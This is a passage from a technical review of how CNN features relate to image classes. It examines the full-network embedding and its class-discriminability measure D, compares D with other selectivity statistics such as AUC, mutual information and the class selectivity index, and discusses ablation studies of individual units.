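| cub200 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 65.5 | −0.3 |
| flowers102 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 93.3 | +3.8 |
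| catsdogs | 89.3 | 89.6 | 89.2 | −0.1 |
| stanforddogs | 78.0 | 79.3 | 78.8 | +0.8 |
| caltech101 | 91.4 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| food101 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 67.0 | +5.6 |
| textures | 69.6 | 69.0 | 73.0 | +3.4 |
| wood | 70.8 | 68.9 | 74.1 | +3.3 |

The embedding improves on fc6 by an average of 2.2 points, and on the better of the two layers for each dataset by an average of 1.9. It gains most on food, flowers, scenes and textures, and little or nothing on birds, pets, dogs and the general objects of caltech101. The group's explanation is that the network had already learned in its original training to tell many of these birds and breeds apart, so its last layers were hard to improve on.

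The gain on wood is uncertain. The group had only 438 images, so they used five-fold cross-validation, and the accuracies have a reported spread of nearly seven points, twice the size of the gain.

The results were not meant to set records, and systems that trained or adapted a whole network beat them by 7.8 points on average. On cub200, the best such system reached 92.3% with the help of about five million extra bird photographs. All of these figures are now dated.

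According to the documentation of *basic fne*, a public implementation of the embedding, the method works with as few as 10 examples per class. The nine tests offer little evidence for this because only wood had a class with so few training images. The flowers102 dataset had 20 per class.

### All layers or three values

The embedding differs from the baseline in having three times as many features, drawing them from every layer, and standardising and coding them. To separate the effects of some of these changes, the group tested two intermediate versions. One keeps the standardised activations as they are. The other sets values between the two cut points to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, to test whether the benefit comes from removing noise near the mean.

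In the 2018 version, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report results for all nine datasets. Averaging these results shows the gain at each step.

| Description of the image | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| fc6 with L2 normalisation | 77.3 | |
| All layers, standardised | 78.3 | +1.0 |
| All layers, values between the cut points set to 0 | 78.4 | +0.1 |
| All layers, coded −1, 0, 1 | 79.6 | +1.1 |

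Setting the middle values to 0 makes almost no difference, probably because they are few and already close to 0. The last step, which gives every activation beyond a cut point the same size, helps more. After it, an activation eight standard deviations above the mean counts no more than one at 0.2.

The effect of coding also varies between datasets. Compared with plain standardisation, coding gains 3.4 points on textures and 2.6 on mit67, but loses 0.8 on flowers102 and 0.7 on catsdogs. Magnitude may therefore carry useful information in some datasets, though differences of less than a point could easily be noise.

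The SVM also trained 10 to 50 times faster on the coded features than on the standardised ones (revised from 20 to 100 times in the 2017 preprint). The fc7 baseline was faster still, at 100 to 650 times, because it has only a third as many features. The difference hardly mattered in practice, since both the embedding and the baseline took a few minutes on one processor.

### A network trained for the wrong task

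In another test, the group swapped the source networks, using the ImageNet network for mit67 and the Places2 network for the other datasets. Across the preprint's seven datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 13.6 points for the embedding and 21.2 for fc7. The 2018 version adds food101 and stanforddogs, which raises the average losses to 16.4 and 24.6 points.

The losses were largest for fine-grained animal datasets. On catsdogs, the embedding fell from 89.2% to 56.2% and fc7 from 89.6% to 38.7%. On flowers102, the embedding lost 4.6 points, compared with 13.7 for fc7. On wood, the embedding lost 0.1 points.

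This is the strongest result in the paper, and it fits the survey, where switching between the same two networks changed D mainly in the fully connected layers. An unsuitable source task should therefore do less harm to a description that includes the convolutional layers. This explanation depends only on features remaining informative, not on using their absence.

The 2018 conclusion slightly exaggerates the contrast. It describes the embedding's advantage as growing from 2.2 to 11.4 points, but the first number is relative to fc6 and the second to fc7. Relative to fc7 in both cases, the advantage grows from 3.2 to 11.4 points. The swapped test has no results for fc6, the better baseline, so it is unclear how fc6 would have done.

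### Whether absence contributes to the gain

Neither version of the paper tests a code without absence, such as one that replaces every −1 with 0, so the 2.2 points don't show that low activations help. They could come from the extra layers, from standardisation, or from limiting the influence of very high activations.

Using C = 1 for both methods may also have favoured the embedding over the fc6 baseline. Multiplying all the inputs of a linear SVM by s has the same effect as multiplying C by s². The baseline vectors have length 1, while a coded vector with 91% non-zero entries has a length of about 106, so the embedding can fit the training images much more closely, as if its C were about 11,000 times larger. Tuning C separately for each method would show whether this favoured the embedding. The three all-layer versions have vectors of similar length, so the comparison between them is fairer.

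Coding may make absence count for more. In the model of a feature that is zero on 60% of images, values above the upper cut point average about +1.4, while those below the lower one are all between −0.5 and −0.25. Coding turns the high values into +1 and the low values into −1. A linear SVM cannot undo this change by reweighting the feature, because the same weight applies to high and low values. The final step in the table therefore reduces the relative influence of strong presence and increases that of absence, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

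Even a test that replaced −1 with 0 would keep most of the information about absent features. If 68% of codes are −1 and 9% are 0, then 88% of the codes that are not 1 are −1. A classifier given only the positions of the 1s could therefore infer most of the −1s, and could use them by giving a feature a negative weight for a class. A more direct test would keep only the codes for presence and forbid negative weights, so that the presence of a feature could count for a class but not against it. Comparing this with an unrestricted SVM would show how much each class's detector gains from features that the class lacks.

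The group set the cut points using labels from mit67, cub200 and flowers102, then tested on the same datasets, so the cut points could be overfitted to them. Some test labels could even have influenced the cut points if the D values came from the original study's merged datasets. But two rounded numbers leave little room for overfitting, and the results show no sign of it. The average gain over fc6 is 2.4 points on those three datasets and 2.2 on the other six. The gain from coding alone is 0.8 points on the three and 1.4 on the six.

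The fixed rule therefore seems to transfer reasonably well between datasets, at least for VGG networks. Replacing VGG16 with VGG19 changed the accuracies by no more than 0.3 points. The experiments did not compare 0.15 and −0.25 with alternatives, such as a single cut at the mean or median. A median cut would be a useful comparison because it gives every feature equal numbers of high and low codes, as long as fewer than half of that feature's activations are exactly zero.

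### Captions, word distances and graphs

The Barcelona group later used the embedding to match photographs with captions (Vilalta, Parés and colleagues, 2017, *Full-Network Embedding in a Multimodal Embedding Pipeline*). Their system learns to place an image and a correct caption close together in a shared space. Replacing a one-layer description with the full-network embedding improved the results by about 3 percentage points on two collections of Flickr photographs and by about 4 on the larger MSCOCO collection. On Flickr30K, a correct caption appeared among the top ten for 73.2% of images, up from 69.5%.

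The images have captions but no class labels, so the system could not compute D and used the fixed cut points instead. Vilalta, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of the Full-Network Embedding on Multimodal Pipelines*, repeated the comparison in four such systems and again found the embedding consistently better. They suggest that three values correspond more naturally to words than real numbers do. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the embedding also adds layers.

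Pérez-Arnal and colleagues used the codes to define a visual distance between concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each concept, they take the most common code of every feature over the concept's images. The similarity of two concepts is then

(features coded 1 for both) / (features coded 1 for at least one),

and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. Absence plays no direct part, because a feature coded −1 for both concepts does not enter the formula. Given how common −1 is, this is a sensible choice. If two unrelated concepts each had the code −1 for 68% of features, they would share about 46% of their features as absences by chance, but only about 5% as presences at a rate of 23%. The paper proposes comparing the measure with existing word distances but leaves the experiments for later.

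*Building Graph Representations of Deep Vector Embeddings* (Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues, 2017) represents absence more explicitly. It turns a dataset into a graph, a network of points and links, with one point for each image and two for each feature. An image is linked to a feature's first point if the feature's activation is unusually high for that image, and to the second if it is unusually low. Other links join features in neighbouring layers and depend only on the CNN's weights.

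To keep the graph sparse, the group moved the cut points to −2.0 and 2.0. The published link counts suggest that an image then links, on average, to fewer than 5% of the features. The textures graph has 5,202 more images than the wood graph and about 2.95 million more links, or roughly 570 links per additional image. With the usual cut points, about 91% of features had a non-zero code in the ImageNet count.

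The cut points of ±2.0 treat presence and absence very differently. A feature that cannot fall below zero can reach a z-score of −2 only if its mean is at least twice its standard deviation. The z-score of an exponentially distributed feature never goes below −1, so the graph can link such a feature to a class by its presence but never by its absence. The links for absence must therefore come from features that are active on most images and vary little relative to their mean.

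The group clustered the points with a community-detection algorithm and compared the resulting clusters of images with the true classes. The normalised mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 for flowers102, 0.44 for mit67, 0.42 for textures and 0.26 for wood. The clusters partly recovered the classes without using labels. The experiment did not include a graph with the absence points removed.

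## How the measure compares with other class statistics

Most other statistics that relate units to classes were designed to find features whose presence characterises a class. In the earlier ten-class example, a feature is on for nine equally sized classes and off for the tenth, so its D is −1 for the tenth class and +0.11 for each of the others. Some of the other statistics also give this feature an extreme score, while others rate it as almost useless.

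### Comparing mean activations

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a formula from neuroscience. For each unit, they calculate the mean activation on every class and then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes. This class selectivity index is 0 if the unit has the same mean on every class and 1 if it is active on only one. If the test feature has a mean of 1 on each class where it is on, then μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is 8/9, so the index is 1/17, or about 0.06.

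The formula can also score any chosen class instead of only the strongest. This signed index is −1 for every class on which a unit is completely silent, as long as the unit is active on some other class. It doesn't take into account how common that silence is in the rest of the dataset. If the feature were on for one class and off for nine, each of the nine would get −1, whereas D would be only −0.11.

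Means can be misleading about presence too. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, constructed two examples with ten classes of 100 images. In one, a unit is active on a single image, and the index for that image's class is 1. D would be only 0.01, because the unit is as inactive on the class's other 99 images as it is on the other classes. In the other example, the unit is highly active on every class but slightly more so on one. The index is 0.06, although D would be +1 if every image of that class activated the unit more than any image of the other classes.

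*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* uses the same name, class selectivity index, for a different formula. For the N images that activate a neuron most, M is the smallest number of classes that account for a set share of the activation, and the index is (N − M)/(N − 1). With N = 100 and ten classes, M cannot exceed 10, so this index cannot fall below about 0.91. Values from the two indices are therefore not comparable.

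### Mutual information and entropy

Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information. This is the average reduction in uncertainty about an image's class from knowing the unit's activation. For the test feature, all the information lies in whether it is on or off, which gives

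−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits.

Mutual information treats presence and absence equally. Identifying one of ten classes takes 3.32 bits, and a feature that is on for one class and off for the other nine scores 0.47 bits, as does the reverse. However, mutual information gives one number for the whole feature, so it doesn't show which class the feature marks, or whether it does so by its presence or its absence.

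The class selectivity index and mutual information can lead to opposite conclusions. Morcos and colleagues trained CNNs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Batch normalisation lowered the class selectivity index but raised mutual information, apparently because units became informative about several classes instead of concentrating on one. D could show whether the extra information came from presence, absence or both, but the study did not measure D. VGG16 is older than batch normalisation, so the balance of positive and negative values in the Barcelona survey may not hold for networks that use it.

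Entropy can also measure how evenly a unit's activity is spread over classes. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) take all of a filter's activations at or above a threshold and calculate the entropy of their class labels. Repeating this as the threshold rises gives an entropy curve, and the area under it is the filter's score, with lower scores meaning higher selectivity. For convolutional layers, their main version treats every position in the activation map as a separate observation with the image's label, while another version uses only each map's maximum.

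For any threshold that the test feature still exceeds, the labels of the images above it are spread evenly over nine classes. Their entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of a feature with no class preference. Calculating the entropy of the labels below a threshold would solve this. With a threshold just above zero, those labels would all belong to the class for which the feature is silent, so the entropy would be 0 bits.

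Agrawal and colleagues used the entropy curve to compare the layers of AlexNet, an earlier CNN than VGG16, before and after further training on 20 object classes. Selectivity increased with depth, and the further training changed it appreciably only in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. In the Barcelona comparison of source tasks, D also changed mainly in the fully connected layers.

A more recent version starts from how often a neuron is active. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, adapted it from research on language models to study a transformer trained on sound. For each class c, they calculate P_c, the share of recordings on which the neuron's activation is positive. They rescale these shares to add up to 1 and take the entropy:

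p_c = P_c / Σ P_c, entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c.

The test feature again has an entropy of 3.17 bits. Kawamura and colleagues keep only the 1 or 2% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so they would discard it. They then assign each remaining neuron to the classes on which it is most often active, which is again a search for presence. Replacing P_c with 1 − P_c would give the test feature an entropy of 0 and make the method a search for absence.

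Rescaling the shares also hides how often a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on only one class has an entropy of 0, whether it is active on 2% of that class's examples or on all of them. The method therefore needs a separate step to remove neurons that are rarely active.

Recording only whether an activation is positive seems to lose little information in the upper layers of a CNN. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation with 1, a classifier's mean average precision fell from 74.1 to 73.7 in the upper layer fc7. In the first convolutional layer it fell from 25.1 to 17.7, probably because 87.5% of the activations there are positive and so become 1. The averaged channels in the Barcelona study are also rarely zero, so this kind of entropy would need a threshold above zero to work on them.

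### AUC and the Mann–Whitney test

The closest alternative to D is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. It is the probability that a random image from the class has a higher activation than a random image from outside it. An AUC of 1 means images from the class always have the higher activation, 0.5 means neither group tends to, and 0 means images from the class always have the lower activation. In the earlier foliage example, the greenhouse image has the higher activation in 42 of the 50 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84. The rescaled value, 2 × AUC − 1, is 0.68, which is close to the D of 0.7.

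For the test feature, the AUC is 0 for the silent class and 5/9 for each of the others. Rescaling gives −1 and +0.11, the same values as D. An AUC near 0 therefore corresponds to a D near −1, and a search for high AUCs alone would miss these cases.

This agreement depends on counting a tied pair as half. The formula printed in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) counts ties as zero. Under that formula, if a feature is on for one class and off for nine, each silent class gets an AUC of 0 instead of 0.44. This is the same score as for the test feature, even though silence is normal for this feature and unusual for the test feature. The problem especially affects units with many zeros after ReLU.

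AUC also differs from D when the two cumulative curves cross. In the earlier example, the florists' activations are above those of all offices and below those of all greenhouses, so their AUC is 0.5 and the feature looks useless. D is +0.5 or −0.5, which at least shows that the feature carries information about florists.

INVERT, by Bykov and colleagues, labels a unit by searching for the combination of classes, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that has the highest AUC. The label "not class ten" would give the test feature an AUC of 1, but it applies to 90% of the images, and INVERT normally allows only labels that apply to at most half. The best allowed label joins any five of the nine active classes with OR and has an AUC of only 0.6. In practice, NOT narrows a positive label, as in "recreational vehicle or truck, and not pickup".

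INVERT's labels, like D, depend on the rest of the dataset. One neuron in ResNet18 was labelled "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added photographs with Chinese and Latin watermarks, its label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

Multiplying the AUC by the number of pairs gives the statistic for the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another. In the foliage example, 60 of the 3,003 possible ways to assign the labels give at least 42 winning pairs, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2.0%. The corresponding probability for D was 3.0%. The Mann–Whitney test is often somewhat better at detecting a general shift like this one, but the KS test can also detect differences such as the florists'.

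Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, use the Mann–Whitney test to check labels for 64 neurons in a CNN that recognises ten types of scene. They find a candidate label for each neuron by contrasting images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum with images that activate it to 20% or less, then search the web for pictures that match the label. Of the 64 neurons, 32 responded to at least 80% of the pictures matching their label, and 29 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test on a separate set of pictures.

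A neuron passed only if it responded more strongly to the target pictures, with a p-value below 0.05, so one that responded reliably more weakly to them would have failed. Swapping the high and low images at the start and reversing the direction of the test would turn the procedure into a search for absence.

A p-value also doesn't show how large the difference is. Sen Sarma and colleagues' scores imply an AUC of about 0.94 for the neuron labelled "crosswalk" and 0.64 for "pole, handrail". Both neurons pass the significance test, although the second would often be more active on an unrelated picture than on a related one.

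The table compares the test feature with features that are on for one class or five classes. A low value of either entropy means high selectivity.

| Statistic | On for 1 class of 10 | On for 5 | On for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, highest and lowest | +1.00, −0.11 | +0.56, −0.56 | +0.11, −1.00 |
| AUC, highest and lowest | 1.00, 0.44 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.56, 0.00 |
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
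| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Entropy of labels above zero (bits) | 0 | 2.32 | 3.17 |
| Activation-probability entropy (bits) | 0 | 2.32 | 3.17 |

### Different verdicts on the same units

Gale and colleagues applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Excluding the misclassified images probably makes the units look more selective than they are on all images. They examined 5,210 units from the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

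One of their measures, maximum informedness, is a unit's hit rate plus the share of images from other classes that fall below the threshold, minus 1, using the threshold and class that give the highest value. It equals the unit's highest positive D. They compared it with the class selectivity index and with precision, here the largest share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. An earlier group had counted units with a precision above 0.75 as object detectors.

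The measures gave very different results. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The fc6 unit with the highest index, 0.93, had a precision of 0.01 when calculated from its top 100 images. Across units, the correlation between the index and precision was 0.38. Maximum informedness was almost unrelated to either, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.15. A list of units with high D values would therefore differ considerably from a list based on either of the other measures.

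The selectivity index was probably so high because many units output zero on most images. The mean over the other classes is then tiny, so even a modest mean on one class pushes the index towards 1. A unit can therefore score high for several classes at once. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's strongest class and 0.831 for its second strongest. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

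Precision has a different weakness. It can be high among a unit's most activating images even when those images are a small share of the class. For one fc6 unit, 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies, but these were only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images. Another 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all. The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, at a threshold where it detects most of the monarch images but the great majority of the images it flags show something else.

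The unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, also responds to monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images it flags belong to other classes, a share they call the "false alarm rate". The true figure must be slightly lower. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the images from other classes can be above the threshold, so, given their image counts, the share can be no more than about 98%. Nearly all the flagged images are still from other classes, because only 0.17% of all the images belong to the class.

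No unit in these layers separated a class from all the others. The best was an fc7 unit that responded more strongly to 8% of the monarchs than to any image of another class. Agrawal and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with 20 broader classes. They found that single filters worked well for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, and that most classes needed about 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of the full layer's performance.

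Gale and colleagues also tested the CNNs VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They looked at 49 units that Network Dissection, which compares activation maps with the outlines of labelled objects, had identified as bus detectors. None had a precision above 0.58 over the top 100 images.

For these units, they also report how often the activation is above zero, which gives a lower limit for D. One VGG-16 unit is active on 93.7% of the bus images and 22.3% of the others, so its D is at least +0.71, yet only 8 of its top 100 images show buses. D reflects how the unit behaves on buses in general, while precision depends on a few extreme activations, which something other than a bus may cause.

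Human judgements gave little support to the high selectivity scores. Gale and colleagues generated synthetic images that strongly activate a unit and asked volunteers whether the images showed a common object. For 59% of the output units, at least 80% of the volunteers saw one. The same was true of only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in fc6. When volunteers agreed on an object for an fc6 unit, it matched the class with the highest selectivity index in only 19% of cases.

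The researchers recommend measures based on hits and false alarms, which supports the general approach behind D. But they recorded only each unit's highest informedness, so their results don't show how strongly AlexNet's units mark classes by absence.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring how well a description such as "pets" fits a unit's activations. Each score uses a list of which images match the description. They proposed two tests that a reliable score should pass:

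- The missing-labels test removes about half of the positive labels at random. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

If the original description is correct, the score should fall in both tests. The researchers required a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They used real units from vision and language models, and simulated ideal units that are active on exactly the images that match a description.

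Five scores passed both tests:

- Correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between activations and labels, with labels coded as 1 or 0.
- Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the means.
- IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images that are both labelled and active, divided by the number that are at least one of these.
- F1 is twice the number of images that are both labelled and active, divided by the number of labelled images plus the number of active ones. It always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.
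- AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. In one experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation, which should not change what a unit represents. Cosine similarity's score for matching units to their known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures, like D, were unaffected.

The version of AUC used by INVERT failed the missing-labels test because it fell for only 53% of real units. The difference between mean activations, the numerator of the class selectivity index, fell for 60%. INVERT's results show a similar preference for narrow labels. For one neuron, a combination of three vehicle classes covering 0.3% of the images had an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required broader labels, the best AUC was 0.92 for a label covering 0.7% of the images and 0.82 for one covering 1.6%.

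### How D would do in the two tests

D was not among the 18 scores, but its result follows from a score that was, called inverse balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares: the share of labelled images on which the unit is active, and the share of unlabelled images on which it is inactive. In terms of hits and false alarms,

inverse balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2.

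Twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is the gap that D measures. D is therefore the value of this gap at the threshold where balanced accuracy is highest if D is positive, or lowest if D is negative.

Inverse balanced accuracy passed the extra-labels test, falling for 99.5% of real units, but failed the missing-labels test, falling for only 64%. D should show the same pattern. D uses the best threshold for each feature–class pair, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fixed share of images as "active" for each score. This difference doesn't matter for an ideal unit that is simply on or off, because it has only one useful threshold.

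The reason for the failure is easy to see with such a unit. Suppose a share p of all images match the description, and the unit is on for exactly those images. Removing half of the labels leaves the hit rate at 1, because the unit is still on for every image that keeps its label. The images that lose their labels now count as false alarms, but they are a small part of a large group. The false-alarm rate rises only to

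(p/2) / (1 − p/2) = p / (2 − p),

and D falls from 1 by the same amount. With extra labels, the unit is on for only half of the enlarged class, and D falls to 0.5 however small p is.

The class counts that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give for their datasets illustrate this. The table assumes classes of equal size. The minimum fall of 0.001 corresponds to 0.002 for D, because D runs from −1 to 1.

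| Dataset | Share of images in a class | Fall in D with half the labels missing | Large enough to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| wood | 14% | 0.077 | yes |
| mit67 | 1.5% | 0.0075 | yes |
| cub200 | 0.5% | 0.0025 | barely |
| imagenet | 0.1% | 0.0005 | no |

Even where D passes, the fall is usually too small to notice. In mit67 it is less than a tenth of the average |D| produced by chance. The same calculation holds for absence if "on" and "off" are swapped, so D also barely distinguishes a feature that is off for one class from one that is off for a few similar classes.

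### A feature for all dogs

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds. A feature that is on for every dog and off for everything else would have a D of +0.88 for each breed. The scores that pass both tests are far lower for a breed, as the following calculation shows.

| Score | One breed | All dogs as one class |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.88 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.09 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 1 |

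Whether 0.88 is too high depends on the purpose. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a description that would let a person predict when the unit is active. "Chihuahua" would be a bad description of this feature, since it leaves out 119 of the 120 breeds. The Barcelona group wanted to know which features set a class apart from the rest of a dataset. For that purpose 0.88 is reasonable, because the feature separates chihuahuas from 88% of the other images.

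A high D is therefore good evidence that a feature helps to distinguish a class, but poor evidence that the feature represents that class. The survey scored only the classes in each dataset, so it could not show whether a broader group would have fitted better. This problem also arises when labels are not removed at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced broad categories with subcategories from WordNet, inverse balanced accuracy fell for only 37% of 400 units.

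The weakness may matter less in practice than the tests suggest. A second experiment measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with a known function, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, but inverse balanced accuracy reached 0.81, the same as F1 and IoU. Most of the units tested were output units, which respond to one known class, so the result may not apply to hidden units with broader or less obvious functions.

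For someone who wants to name features as well as characterise classes, correlation is the most natural companion to D. If a feature is simply on or off, p is the share of images in the class and q is the share on which the feature is on, then

correlation = D × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ).

The correlation has the same sign as D, and the square root penalises a feature that is on much more or less often than the class occurs. The square root is about 0.1 for the dog feature and a single breed. For the test feature and its silent class it is 1, so the correlation is −1. F1, IoU and cosine similarity cannot express absence this way, because after ReLU they are all 0 for a silent class, whether the feature is silent on that class alone or on nearly everything.

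In the earlier idealised case of an fc7 unit that is off only for four species of water bird, D was −0.98 for each species, but the correlation would be only −0.50. The correlation is weaker because knowing that the unit is off narrows the choice to four species but doesn't identify which one. A drawback of correlation is that, unlike D, it depends on the size of the activations. With real features, a few extremely high values can change it considerably.

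## What happens when class-selective features are removed or suppressed

D and the other class statistics measure how a feature's activations differ between classes, but not how the network uses those activations. A unit could respond to every greenhouse and nothing else, yet have no effect on the network's output if all its outgoing weights were zero. Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and measuring how the output changes.

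### Ablation and its blind spot for absence

The simplest change is ablation, which holds a unit's activation at a fixed value for every image, usually zero but sometimes the unit's mean activation. In a convolutional layer, the whole channel takes this value.

The choice matters when a feature's absence characterises a class. The earlier test feature, for example, is on (activation 1) for nine equally sized classes and off for the tenth.

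| | Nine classes with the feature on | Tenth class |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1 | 0 |
| After setting it to zero | 0 | 0 |
| After setting it to its mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a network classifies images into ten equally common classes, and one feature has an activation of 1 on images of nine classes and 0 on images of the tenth. The feature has a weight of −2 on the tenth class's score. Zeroing it changes nothing on images of the tenth class, however much the network relies on the feature being inactive there. On images of the other nine classes, zeroing raises the tenth class's score by 2, so the network may start to mistake them for the tenth. Setting the feature to its mean of 0.9 would lower the tenth class's score by 1.8 on its own images, which tests the dependence directly.

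Morcos and colleagues compared setting a unit's activation to zero with setting it to its mean in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, and found that using the mean reduced accuracy considerably more. One possible reason is that zeroing changes nothing where the activation was already zero, while using the mean replaces an informative zero with a moderate activation. Morcos and colleagues used zero for their main experiments, and most later studies did the same.

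### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They zeroed one unit or channel at a time and recorded the change in test loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right class. They compared this change with the unit's class selectivity index, which contrasts its mean activation on the class that activates it most with its mean activation on the other classes.

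If networks depended mainly on selective units, removing more selective units would do more harm. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective channels mattered no more than unselective ones. Measuring selectivity by mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

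In the same study, networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which they can fit only by memorising images, lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may be unnecessary or even harmful, and that studying a network through such units may be misleading.

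### Damage to individual classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class, so *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the accuracy of each class separately. It used AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over 365 classes, these two losses reduce overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in this layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy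 by as much as one point.

The most damaged of 365 classes will always look somewhat bad by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. To check whether chance explained the damage, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, instead of single units. The most damaged class then lost clearly less accuracy, so the damage from removing single units was not just an effect of picking the largest of many numbers.

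Removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Selectivity was a less precise guide to which class that would be. A classifier that used each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes identified the most damaged class for 38% of units in networks it was not trained on, far more than guessing would.

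Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of channels from a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, then tested the network on separate images with groups of channels removed. They measured how well the network told the class from all others, where chance is 50%.

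| Channels removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for the other classes were similar, and removing a class's top 20 channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average. Most of the network's ability to recognise a class therefore depends on a small group of channels in this layer, even though that group contributes little to overall accuracy.

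Bau and colleagues also report that the important channels were mostly positively correlated with their classes, which suggests that the network relies mainly on presence. Their measure counts false alarms as well as missed images, so it could have detected some of the damage from removing a channel whose absence indicates a class. But zeroing such a channel barely affects how the network processes the class's own images, so the method is still more sensitive to presence.

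### How both results can hold

Zeroing a unit can change the output only for images that activate it. If a unit is active on only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then fails completely on that class. Removing an unselective unit can affect every image. A weak or negative correlation between selectivity and overall damage is therefore partly a result of the method, and can occur even when the network depends heavily on selective units for particular classes.

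In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed single units from layers fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet and VGG-19. They measured the loss on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the five that the network recognised best in each class. In fc6, removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less, with a correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss of −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19. In fc7, the correlation was only about −0.1 in both networks.

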